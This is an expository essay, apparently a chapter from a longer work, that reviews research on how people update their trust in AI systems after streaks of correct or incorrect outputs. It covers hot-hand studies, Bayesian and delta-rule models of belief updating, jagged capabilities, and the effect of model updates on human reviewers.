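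Researchers still dispute whether the Cornell data contain a widespread hot hand. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, found that the evidence against chance came from one of the 26 players, who hit 16 shots in a row after missing 15 out of 18. They also argue that the existing shooting experiments are too small to detect realistic amounts of streakiness. The best evidence for individual players comes from repeated sessions. Miller and Sanjurjo (2014), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, tested eight Spanish semi-professionals. One of them shot six sessions of 300 shots and showed a hot hand at first and again six months later. Other players did worse after recent success.

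So at least some players get hot, and believing in the hot hand isn't a mistake in itself. People might still greatly overestimate how strong it is. Ritzwoller and Romano conclude that nobody has measured belief and streakiness in a way that allows a direct comparison.

A reviewer can make the same statistical mistake as the original researchers. If she uses a short log to compare how often a success follows three successes with how often one follows three failures, she'll tend to miss real clustering. For 40 outputs from a system that is right half the time, this method understates the difference by about 20 percentage points on average.

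The dispute also shows when it makes sense to expect an AI's streak to continue. According to Miller and Sanjurjo, this expectation is a fallacy only where good outcomes come at a constant rate. AI errors often cluster, and when they do, a streak gives the reviewer information that the overall success rate doesn't. Suppose a coding agent gets its tasks in batches. Half the batches involve familiar code, where it is right 98% of the time, and half involve unfamiliar code, where it is right 60% of the time. Overall, it is right 79% of the time. If the first three changes in a batch are right, there is an 81% chance that the batch involves familiar code and a 91% chance that the fourth change will also be right. If the first change is wrong, the chance that the second will be right falls to 62%.

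In this example the reviewer should relax a little during a good batch and look harder after an error. But when the next batch starts, she should go back to 79%, however long the streak was. (This assumes that she already knows the two rates. If she doesn't, the streak also tells her something about them.)

### When people expect a streak to continue

People sometimes expect a streak to continue and sometimes expect it to end. Ayton and Fischer argued in 2004 that people expect continuation when they think the results come from human skill, and reversal when they think they come from an inanimate chance process. Burns and Corpus found in the same year that the expectation depends on whether people think the process is random. In 2010, Caruso, Waytz and Epley found that the more intentional a process seems, the more people expect its streaks to continue. AI systems are hard to place on these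 scales because they are machines that appear to have skills and goals.

These comparisons vary both the source of the outcomes and what people know about the underlying rate, though. People know that a coin comes up heads half the time, but not how often a particular salesman makes a sale. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (Rao and Hastie, 2023) separated the two factors in six experiments. People saw sequences of eight outcomes from a random device, a person pursuing a goal or a financial market, with different knowledge of the underlying rate. They mostly expected a streak to continue, and more so the longer it was, but they leaned towards a reversal when the source was a random device with a known rate of 50%.

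This suggests that much of what looks like a hot-hand belief is ordinary learning about an unknown success rate. Reviewers rarely know an AI system's error rate in advance, so on this account they will expect its successes to continue, whether they think of it as a machine or as something like a colleague.

Asparouhova, Hertzel and Lemmon found in 2009 that people tend to expect short streaks to reverse and long ones to continue. Rabin's urn model gives the same pattern, since each success uses up some of the imagined supply of successes but also suggests that the urn held more of them to begin with. A reviewer's confidence could therefore rise little after the first few correct outputs and then grow faster than it should.

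### Paying for lucky predictions

An experiment by Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015) let people see streaks from a coin and from a mysterious predictor at the same time. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang repeated it with 750 students in Singapore in *When Transparency Fails* (2024). The students bet on five coin flips. One of them usually supplied the coin, and volunteers flipped it in front of everyone. Each student also had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one flip, and could spend 10 of their 300 points to open an envelope before betting on that flip. Otherwise, they could open it for free after the flip.

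The predictions were no better than chance, because the experimenters put "heads" in half of the envelopes and "tails" in the other half. They split the envelopes again in every round, so some students were certain to see a perfect record. The first prediction was correct for 363 students, the first two for 178, the first three for 85 and all four for 44.

Something similar happens when many people try the same AI system. If 1,000 teams each try an agent that gets 10% of its changes wrong, about 120 of them will see it get the first 20 right, and each of those teams knows only its own record.

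Among students who weren't told where the predictions came from, 22% bought the next prediction after two correct ones, 27% after three, and 36% after four. Across the whole experiment, streaks in the coin flips themselves at first had the opposite effect. After two heads in a row, students were 16 percentage points less likely to bet on heads, though after four they were more likely to.

A student who pays may sometimes be reasoning well from a mistaken suspicion. Suppose a student thinks there is a 1% chance that the experimenters have a trick for predicting the flips perfectly. After four correct predictions, Bayes' rule raises that chance to 14%, and the chance that the next prediction is right to 57%. Because a winning bet paid double, opening the envelope would be worth 10 points to anyone who planned to bet more than about 72.

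The results partly fit this explanation. Students who knew only that the coin was random were still more likely to pay after a streak. Powdthavee and colleagues told another group exactly how they had divided up the predictions, so those students knew that the predictions were random too. In that group, streaks had no detectable effect, and only 12% paid after three correct predictions and 16% after four.

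The one exception was when the 10 points went to a charity instead of the experimenters. Students then gave more often after a streak, even though they knew how the predictions had been produced. After two correct predictions 28% gave, after three 32%, and after four 45%. The researchers suggest that these students hoped a good deed would keep their luck going, which a trick can't explain. Only about eleven students in each group saw four correct predictions, so the figures for four are very rough.

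### Streaks from an AI

*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) reports the most direct test with AI. The 900 participants, recruited online, all saw the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures. A third of them believed that the sequences came from an AI model's stock market predictions, a third from a person's predictions, and a third from dice. After each sequence, participants said whether they would "count on" the ninth outcome being a success. The researchers picked one answer at random and paid a £0.75 bonus if it was correct.

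The labels accurately described where the sequences came from. The researchers had asked ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot to predict whether a stock would rise or fall, given only its ups and downs on the previous five days, and had given people the same task. A dice roll counted as a success if it beat a threshold that was fixed for the whole sequence but unknown to participants. The researchers then picked 24 sequences that they could show to all three groups.

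To test how people react to the success rate, they paired each sequence with one that swapped successes and failures, so that six successes became two. To test how people react to a recent streak, they paired each sequence with its reverse, so that 11110101 became 10101111, which has the same number of successes but ends on a streak.

They dropped the fastest and slowest 5% of participants, as planned, which left 810. The first two columns of results below are regression estimates, and the others are average differences in people's answers.

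| Source | Counted on the next after mostly failures | Counted on the next after mostly successes | Effect of a higher success rate | Effect of a success streak coming late instead of early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | just over 20% | about 80% | +56 points | close to zero |
| Human | just over 20% | about 80% | +61 points | close to zero |
| Dice | about 40% | about 65% | +30 points | −13 points |

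People treated the AI's record much more like a person's than like a series of dice rolls. Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", between the two, but the evidence that people treat it differently from a human is weak. A test on each participant's average reaction found no significant difference between AI and human sources. Their regression did find one, but it accounts for differences between people only in general optimism, not in how strongly they react to successes, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

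A late streak of successes didn't make people more willing to count on the AI. In the regression, they were slightly less willing, a difference that just reaches statistical significance. So these participants extrapolated the AI's overall success rate but showed no hot-hand belief. In an unplanned analysis, participants who did worse on questions about statistics and reasoning were less willing to count on the AI after recent successes, while the order of successes and failures hardly affected the others.

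The dice group made a clearer mistake. If every threshold is equally likely, the next roll after six successes in eight has about a 70% chance of success, whatever the order of the earlier rolls. These participants reacted less to the success rate than the others did, and they thought success was less likely after a recent streak, which is the gambler's fallacy.

Yes-or-no answers can't show whether people extrapolated too much from the AI's record, because someone who is 51% sure its next prediction will be right and someone who is 99% sure both say yes. Starting from a uniform prior, the next prediction has a 70% chance of being right after six successes in eight, and a 30% chance after two. Anyone who wants the bonus should then say yes every time in the first case and no every time in the second, so yes rates of 80% and 20% don't look excessive. But many people don't answer that way.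 Rabin describes *probability matching*, in which people who think an outcome has a 70% chance predict it about 70% of the time instead of always. Rao and Hastie also found that the bias towards reversal looked bigger when people had to choose between two answers than when they gave a probability.

A uniform prior may be too generous here. Predicting a stock's next move from five ups and downs is close to guessing, and a participant who knew this should have stayed near 50% even after six correct predictions out of eight. By that standard, people read too much into the AI's record. Herold and colleagues deliberately left open whether the inferences were correct. When Biswas and colleagues asked for numerical estimates of an AI's accuracy, people adjusted their estimates too little.

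At the end of the experiment, participants learned how many of their answers had been right, then chose whether their last sequence should come from an AI or a person. About four in five of those who had seen only dice chose the AI, although they had seen no predictions from either. The share was about the same among those who had watched human predictions. Among those who had watched the AI, it was 47% when the experimenters had arranged for most people's answers to be wrong, and 65% when they had arranged for most to be right. Some people in the AI group may have wanted a change, and half of the sequences they had seen were mostly failures.

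The experiment did not test a perfect record, which is the case that matters most to a reviewer who has seen 20 good changes and no bad ones. Every sequence contained at least two failures, and no streak was longer than five. A perfect record might impress people far more than six successes out of eight, or it might make them suspect that an error is due. Participants also saw only the words "success" and "failure", whereas a reviewer has read the work and may have an opinion on how hard each task was.

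## How far belief moves after each success or failure

In the experiments that Benjamin (2018) reviewed in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, people given evidence usually change their beliefs less than Bayes' rule implies they should. Belief in the law of small numbers would have the opposite effect, making reviewers change their beliefs too much after a few correct outputs. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, summarise the findings as mostly under-inference, especially when the evidence is strong, with more over-inference when it is weak.

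### Weak and strong evidence

Griffin and Tversky's 1992 explanation is that people respond to how lopsided a sample is and give too little weight to its size. Suppose a reviewer knows that an AI system is right either 60% or 40% of the time, and considers both equally likely. Each correct output multiplies the odds that it is the 60% system by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each error divides them by 1.5, so only the lead of successes over errors matters. Three right out of 3, 8 out of 13 and 18 out of 33 all give a lead of three, and each justifies being 77% sure that it is the 60% system. But 3 out of 3 is a perfect record and 18 out of 33 is close to half, so someone who goes by the proportion will be too confident after the first and not confident enough after the last.

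*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) gives a more general account, in which people know which way to move their belief but not exactly how far, so they move too far on weak evidence and not far enough on strong evidence. The researchers found this pattern in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets.

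A single correct output is often very weak evidence. Suppose the coding agent is right either 95% or 99% of the time, and the reviewer considers both equally likely. One correct change should make her 51% sure that the agent's rate is 99%, and 20 in a row should make her about 70% sure. If the first change is wrong instead, she should be 83% sure that the rate is 95%. According to this account, she would read too much into each success and too little into the error.

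Other research complicates the prediction. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) found that the same evidence moved people too little when they judged the underlying state and too much when they forecast the next outcome. Reviewers do both when they judge how reliable an AI is and forecast whether its next output will be correct. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts overreaction in complex environments with noisy signals, conditions that seem very similar to those of reviewing an agent's code. Finding out how people respond to an AI's record requires measuring their beliefs after every output.

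### Half a step at a time

Biswas and colleagues ran an experiment with 240 people and 7,200 trials in total. Each person did three tasks of ten trials with a simulated AI. The AI was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and said how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

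How far a belief should move depends on how strong the prior is, so the researchers measured that too. Before each task, participants estimated how likely the AI was to get its next answer right, and what their estimate would become if that answer was right or if it was wrong. Suppose someone says 60%, and would go up to 64% after a success and down to 54% after a failure. A Bayesian would give these answers if their prior was equivalent to having seen 5.4 successes and 3.6 failures, since 6.4/10 is 64% and 5.4/10 is 54%. The strength of that prior, n₀, is the total, 9. The gap between the two hypothetical estimates is 1/(n₀ + 1), so a wider gap means a weaker prior.

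The Bayesian step after the t-th outcome is

(outcome − Bayesian belief before it) / (n₀ + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For this person, a first success calls for (1 − 0.6)/10, or 4 percentage points. The researchers then compared the actual steps with the Bayesian ones. A slope of 1 would mean that people followed Bayes' rule, and the slope was 0.52, so this person would typically rise to about 62% instead of 64%. That estimate uses only 3,430 updates, because many people gave hypothetical answers that made no sense as a prior. Looser rules, which kept up to 6,560 updates, gave slopes between 0.47 and 0.49.

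This test compares people with their own stated priors, so someone who barely updates, and expected to barely update, doesn't count as under-inferring. The result could therefore mean that people learn too slowly, or that they overestimate in advance how much one outcome will sway them. Careless answers to the hypothetical questions would also pull the slope below 1.

Participants' priors varied a lot. They were 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation, which is about twice the Bayesian step in the example. Priors also depended on the previous task. For every 10 points higher a participant's belief was at the end of one task, their prior for the next was 3.0 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one. So someone who finished the picture questions at 90% would start the grammar task 12 to 17 points higher than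 someone who finished them at 50%, even though the AI was usually wrong on grammar. Once the researchers accounted for belief at the end of the earlier task, the AI's actual accuracy in that task made no detectable difference to the next prior.

Biswas and colleagues treat complete resetting as the rational benchmark. That seems too strict, because participants used the same AI throughout and could reasonably think an AI that is good at one task is more likely to be good at another. In this experiment, though, the carried-over belief did not help participants with the grammar task.

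People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in their own ability.

### Most reports don't move

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (August 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that reported belief did not change after 67.3% of trials. The average of half a step therefore hides the fact that people mostly keep the same belief after an outcome, rather than adjusting it a little each time. The slope was 0.49 across all the reports in this analysis, but 0.95 among those that changed.

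The 0.95 describes only the reports that moved and doesn't estimate how fast people learn. The researchers therefore warn against concluding that people either ignore an outcome or learn from it almost perfectly. Suppose Bayes' rule calls for a rise of 4 points after each success, and a reviewer's private belief rises by only 2, but she changes her answer only once her belief has moved by 10. She gives the same answer after four successes, then raises it by 10 points after the fifth. That jump is two and a half times the Bayesian step, even though her belief has been moving at half the Bayesian rate. An unchanged report might also mean that she rounds her answers, is tired of the question or hasn't changed her mind.

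Surprise had the largest effect on whether people changed their report. The further an outcome was from what they expected, the more likely they were to change it. They were somewhat less likely to change it after a success than after an equally surprising failure. People changed their report about 37% of the time in the first three trials of a task, and 29% to 33% of the time after that.

Some people never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy in all 30 trials. They saw outcomes about as surprising as the others did, and their initial estimates were about as far off, roughly 30 points on average. By the end of a task they were still about 30 points off, while the others were 21 points off. So at least some of those unchanged estimates reflected missed chances to learn.

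Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found a similar pattern in people's beliefs about an answer, rather than about the AI's reliability. The 377 participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21, then saw an AI's opinion. Their beliefs hardly changed when they were already fairly sure and the AI agreed, and changed most when the AI contradicted a strong belief.

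These results fit poorly with the idea that people overreact to weak evidence. A success from an AI that someone already expects to succeed is very weak evidence, and people usually didn't change their reported belief after one. However, some of the changes they did report may still be overreactions, since a person who wants to move up by 1 point may well move the slider by 5.

### Two models of trial-by-trial learning

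Researchers have also tried to predict each person's next answer from the outcomes they have seen. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a Beta distribution with two running totals, α for successes and β for failures:

- trust = α/(α + β)
- after a success, add *w*ₛ to α
- after a failure, add *w*_f to β

If both weights are 1, this is Bayes' rule. If *w*_f is 2, each failure counts as two.

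Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 people who worked with four simulated threat-detecting drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Most people started with a positive attitude, and in general the failure weight was larger than the success weight. The model's typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. It made poor predictions for people whose trust swung up and down, whom Guo and Yang call "oscillators". They also identified a group of "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did.

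The *delta rule* keeps only the current belief and moves it part of the way towards each new outcome:

new belief = old belief + *a* × (outcome − old belief)

The learning rate, *a*, is between 0 and 1. The table shows three imaginary reviewers who start at 60% and see four correct outputs, then an error. The two Beta reviewers start with α = 6 and β = 4. The last row shows where each reviewer would end up if the error came first.

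| Outcome | Beta, equal weights | Beta, failures count double | Delta rule, *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Right | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Right | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Right | 69% | 69% | 71% |
| Right | 71% | 71% | 74% |
| Wrong | 67% | 63% | 66% |
| *Final belief if the error came first* | 67% | 63% | 70% |

In the Beta model, the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final belief because the model only keeps their totals. As those totals grow, each new outcome moves the belief less. Under the delta rule, updates don't shrink with experience and older outcomes count for less, so an early error lowers the final belief less than a late one.

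Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared several such models on data from 240 students, who classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each piece of advice, the students learned whether it was right and estimated the chance that the next piece would be right. In seven of eight conditions, the best model was a two-speed delta rule. It assumes that people keep a slow estimate and a fast one, and normally report the slow one but switch to the fast one when the two are far enough apart. Across conditions, the average learning rate was 0.01 to 0.04 for the slow estimate and 0.11 to 0.44 for the fast one.

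A Bayesian model with equal weights and a fixed reliability did poorly, because the latest outcome had too much influence on people's answers. It was the best model for at most 9% of the people in any condition, counting only those whose data clearly favoured one model. That doesn't make them irrational. The adviser's reliability changed without warning in seven of the eight conditions, and someone who suspects such changes should give recent outcomes more weight. (The two-speed rule also won in the one condition where reliability stayed constant, but nobody had told those students that it would.)

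People also differed a great deal. In one condition, a model with no learning best fit 47% of the students with clear results. Students in this condition had been told at the start that the adviser was 90% reliable, and its reliability dropped to 70% for only part of the experiment.

Someone who learns by the delta rule will overrate an agent after a lucky streak. If a reviewer correctly estimates an agent's accuracy at 80% and it then gets 20 outputs in a row right, her estimate will rise to 98% with a learning rate of 0.1, or to 89% with a rate of 0.03.

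### Why a failure moves belief more than a success

When belief is high, a failure should move it further than a success does. A Bayesian whose prior is equivalent to seeing eight successes and two failures starts at 80%. A success raises that to 82%, and a failure lowers it to 73%. So a sharp fall in trust after one error isn't enough to show that someone is biased against errors.

A larger failure weight in the Beta model also lowers the level where trust eventually settles. Someone who counts each failure of a 90% reliable system twice will end up near 82%, however long they watch. The two-speed delta rule can also produce stronger reactions to failures, but without weighting them more. With the average values from one group of students, belief starts at 78%, the learning rates are 0.03 and 0.35, and the reported belief switches from the slow estimate to the fast one when they are more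 than 31 points apart. Four successes raise the reported belief to 81%, and one failure brings it back to 78%. A second failure in a row triggers the switch, and the reported belief drops to 41%. An unbroken run of successes from the start can never trigger it, because both estimates begin at 78% and can't get more than 22 points apart as they rise. These values are group averages and may not describe any single student.

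Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm do better. They called this preference *algorithm aversion*. Their result is the best-known evidence that people judge an algorithm's errors too harshly.

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues tested how long trust stays lower after a run of confident errors. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. Normally 70% of the answers were right, and the right ones had higher scores. For some participants, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but had high confidence scores, and the later answers returned to the normal pattern.

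Those five answers lowered people's bets by an estimated 1.4 cents. In the last 20 rounds, these participants judged the AI's answers about as well as people who had never seen the bad run (90% correct against 92%), but they still bet less (5.3 cents on average against 6.8). A single confidently wrong answer lowered bets by about 0.5 cents, which is too little to distinguish from chance. When the bad answers were all about maths or all about trivia, bets on the other subject also fell, by about half as much.

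Dhuliawala and colleagues also gave some participants five answers that were right but had low confidence scores. These lowered bets less than the confidently wrong answers did. The confidence scores were misleading in both cases, so this doesn't compare an ordinary failure with an ordinary success. Five confident errors also gave people a good reason to doubt the scores, so some of their caution was sensible.

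### Whether late errors hurt more

The delta rule implies that an error lowers final trust most when it comes last. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. The 364 participants acted as either military security officers or social media moderators and watched an AI classify 14 images. The AI made either no mistakes or one, which came first, last or at a random point. Every mistake was a false alarm, but some were more serious than others. At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

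Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. In the military setting, a serious final mistake left trust 0.85 points lower than no mistake, but no comparison in the social media setting was statistically significant.

The evidence on timing alone is weaker. Average trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. Among people who saw a mistake, the effect of timing was barely statistically significant. Participants also gave their rating right after the last image, when a final mistake was fresh in their minds. One participant who saw the AI get only the first image wrong wrote that it "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

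If an agent's error rate is constant, a mistake in the first of 14 outputs is as informative about that rate as a mistake in the last. A reviewer who reacts more to the later mistake may keep checking an agent that has just made its only mistake, but relax with an equally unreliable one that made its only mistake early.

### Failures too rare to show up

A reviewer can overreact to a failure only if she sees one. If an agent gets 5% of its outputs wrong, the chance that ten outputs contain no errors is 0.95^10, or 60%. The chance of exactly one error is 32%, and the chance of two or more is 9% (figures are rounded).

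If many reviewers each check ten outputs from such an agent and use the share that contain errors as its error rate, their estimates will be about right on average, but most of them will conclude that the agent makes no mistakes. A reviewer who starts from a uniform prior avoids this, because her expected error rate after ten clean outputs is still 8%.

Psychologists call a related finding the *description-experience gap*. Compared with people who have read the odds, people who learn about a risk by sampling outcomes tend to act as if rare events were less likely, partly because many of those who sample have never seen the rare event. Strickland and colleagues suggest that learning a system's reliability from experience may similarly differ from being told what it is.

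People may forget most of a long record, so a longer one doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A reviewer who follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1 gives 65% of the weight to the last ten outputs, even if she has seen 500. If she believes the agent is right 95% of the time, one error lowers her belief to 86%, and ten correct outputs bring it back to 95%. At a learning rate of 0.03, the last ten outputs get 26% of the weight, so she remembers past errors for longer.

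## When the track record does not cover the next task

A clean run is evidence only about outputs like those in the run. Suppose the reviewer has now read 50 of the coding agent's changes, and all were correct. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 6%. But 48 of those changes were easy, such as small bug fixes, and only 2 were hard, such as database migrations. For hard changes alone, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or about 78%.

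An agent that never fails on easy changes but gets 60% of hard ones wrong would get two hard changes right 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If hard changes make up 4% of its work, its overall error rate is 2.4%, within the 6% limit. If the team is pleased with the agent and makes hard changes half of its work, the error rate rises to 30%, although the agent has not changed.

The 6% limit holds only for work with the same mix of easy and hard changes, and a good record often leads people to shift that mix. The expected error rate has the same problem. Starting from a uniform prior, it is 1.9% if she pools all 50 changes, but 25% for hard changes alone.

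### A limit for each kind of task

The reviewer needs 59 clean outputs to bring the 95% upper limit on the error rate down to 5%. If she wants that limit separately for each kind of task, she needs 59 of each kind. Each added limit also raises the chance that at least one is too low, which can be as high as 40% with ten limits. She can correct for this by dividing the 5% risk among the kinds, which makes each limit stricter.

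| Kinds of task | Clean outputs needed for separate limits of 5% | Clean outputs needed to be 95% sure of all the limits at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 118 | 144 |
| 5 | 295 | 450 |
| 10 | 590 | 1,040 |

These figures assume that she can pick which kind of change to read next. If she reads changes as they arrive and only 4% are hard, she'll need to read about 1,475 to see 59 hard ones. At fifteen minutes each, that takes about 369 hours, compared with about 15 hours if she reads only the 59 hard ones.

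She may not need a tight limit everywhere. If an error in the documentation would do almost no harm, a handful of clean outputs is enough there, and she can use the time she saves to check migrations.

A bigger difficulty is that the reviewer may not know where one kind of task ends and another begins. AI researchers call a system *jagged* when it does well on some tasks and badly on others that look similar or easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading systems this way and adds that they struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems.

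In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares an AI system with uneven abilities to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the system knows how to do. Between them it has to guess from the nearest things it knows, so long spans are dangerous. If 2-metre spans alternate with 8-metre ones, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but the person still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. This is one way a model's benchmark scores can improve while its users still run into surprising failures.

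A random sample of the reviewer's own tasks avoids this distortion because it includes each kind of task as often as she meets it. But she still can't tell from the sample where the long spans are. In Gans's model, finding them through experience is slow when performance is rough or tasks differ in many ways. The model is theoretical and assumes that the right answers to similar tasks are related.

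### What people infer from one answer about another

When a record doesn't cover a task, people guess how the model will do from the tasks they think are similar. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, named this the *human generalization function*. It takes a question, a model's answer to it and a second question, and gives the person's belief that the model will answer the second question correctly.

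To measure it, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 pairs of predictions, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their prediction, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs where they would. Its predictions suggest that a wrong answer is more likely to change someone's belief than a right one (46% against 32%).

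When people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, correctly worked out a quantity in economics but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked players swapping positions in a football match but failed on an almost identical question. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

A more capable model can therefore produce worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic problems, and every answer is right. The second model looks good at mathematics in general, so the user may give it problems in all three subjects. If the problems are split equally among them, a third of its answers are wrong.

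They also tested eight real models on how well people's beliefs matched their answers. GPT-4 scored best when trusting a wrong answer and doubting a right one counted equally, but worst when trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much. The gap in the second case was tiny (0.379 against 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1), and the beliefs were estimates from the small language model.

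### Why intuitions about skill misfire

How a person does on one task is usually a good guide to how they will do on others. Someone who can do calculus can almost always add, so a short exam can show what a student knows. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that users reason about AI the same way, assuming it has a single level of ability and judging how hard a task is by how hard people find it.

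Suppose a strong student solves 90% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 70% and 10%. Solving an easy problem multiplies the odds that a student is strong by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and solving a hard one multiplies them by 6. Failing an easy problem divides the odds by 3, and failing a hard one divides them by only 2.25. So solving a hard problem and failing an easy one are the most informative results.

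Dreyfuss and Raux tested this reasoning with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, but it got about a fifth wrong however hard people found them. None of the human test-takers had such a constant error rate. People still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's results. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

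Experience didn't fully correct this. In another experiment, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of problems, whether easy or hard, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and a human-like style, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

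A reviewer who watches an AI agent complete a difficult migration may conclude that she no longer needs to read its trivial edits. That conclusion would be sound for a senior colleague, but for an AI she needs evidence that it also handles trivial edits reliably.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between explaining a concept and using it. The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, its own examples of the concept were still wrong 40% of the time. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a good definition rules most of them out, but a model can define a concept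 correctly and still misunderstand it in ways no person would. The researchers note that a model's score on one kind of question still predicts its performance on more questions of that kind. All seven models are now old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

Other studies find that people judge AI by human standards. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI about 30 points lower when it missed a person near the track, and about another 12 points lower if that person was easy for a human to see. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people predict other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's.

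But the effect on behaviour may be small. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram. The attempts included one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on a new diagram, which would earn them $0.50 if the AI drew it correctly. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. However, errors on easy diagrams did more to lower participants' questionnaire ratings of how useful they expected AI to be.

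The number of errors mattered slightly more. Bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. If people had taken the AI's success rate at face value, the chance to use it would have been worth $0.20 less after five errors than after one. But they had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the AI.

### When the system changes

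The strictest approach is to restart the count of correct outputs from zero when the vendor updates the model behind the coding agent or when the agent gets new tools. An agent that has only edited files, for example, has no record of running commands on a live database.

An update can do harm even if it makes the system more accurate overall. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and she has learned to trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. If they are a tenth of her patients and all the errors fall on them, the AI is now wrong about one in five of the patients for whom she had stopped checking.

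In one experiment, people played a game in which they decided whether to accept an AI's judgment of objects on an assembly line. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as always misjudging blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Compared with no update, players did better when the update only removed errors, but worse when it introduced errors in new places, because they had to learn the pattern again.

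Bansal and colleagues propose a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version of a model got right that the new version also gets right. When they retrained simple models on more data, accuracy rose, but in one medical example the score was only 40%. They also found that penalising new errors during training can raise the score somewhat with little loss of accuracy.

People can easily accept an update that makes an AI agent worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants corrected an agent as it moved around a small grid. Most of them then compared the old version with an updated one and chose which to keep, having been told that updates could make the agent worse. People who saw both versions on the board where they had just corrected the agent chose correctly for only 42.0% of the harmful updates and adopted the rest. Those who saw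 them on the board where the two versions' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

Many of the mistakes were probably errors of generalisation, because an update that helps on one board can hurt on most others. The more revealing comparison is also hard to set up outside a laboratory, because someone has to know where the two versions differ.

Users may get no notice of a change. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people classified images with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for 90% of the first 72 images, then for 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24, and then for 90% again. The first drop did not substantially change how much people said they trusted the advice. That isn't very surprising, since it meant about six errors in 24 images instead of two or three. Over the whole experiment, people followed 45% of the wrong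 advice.

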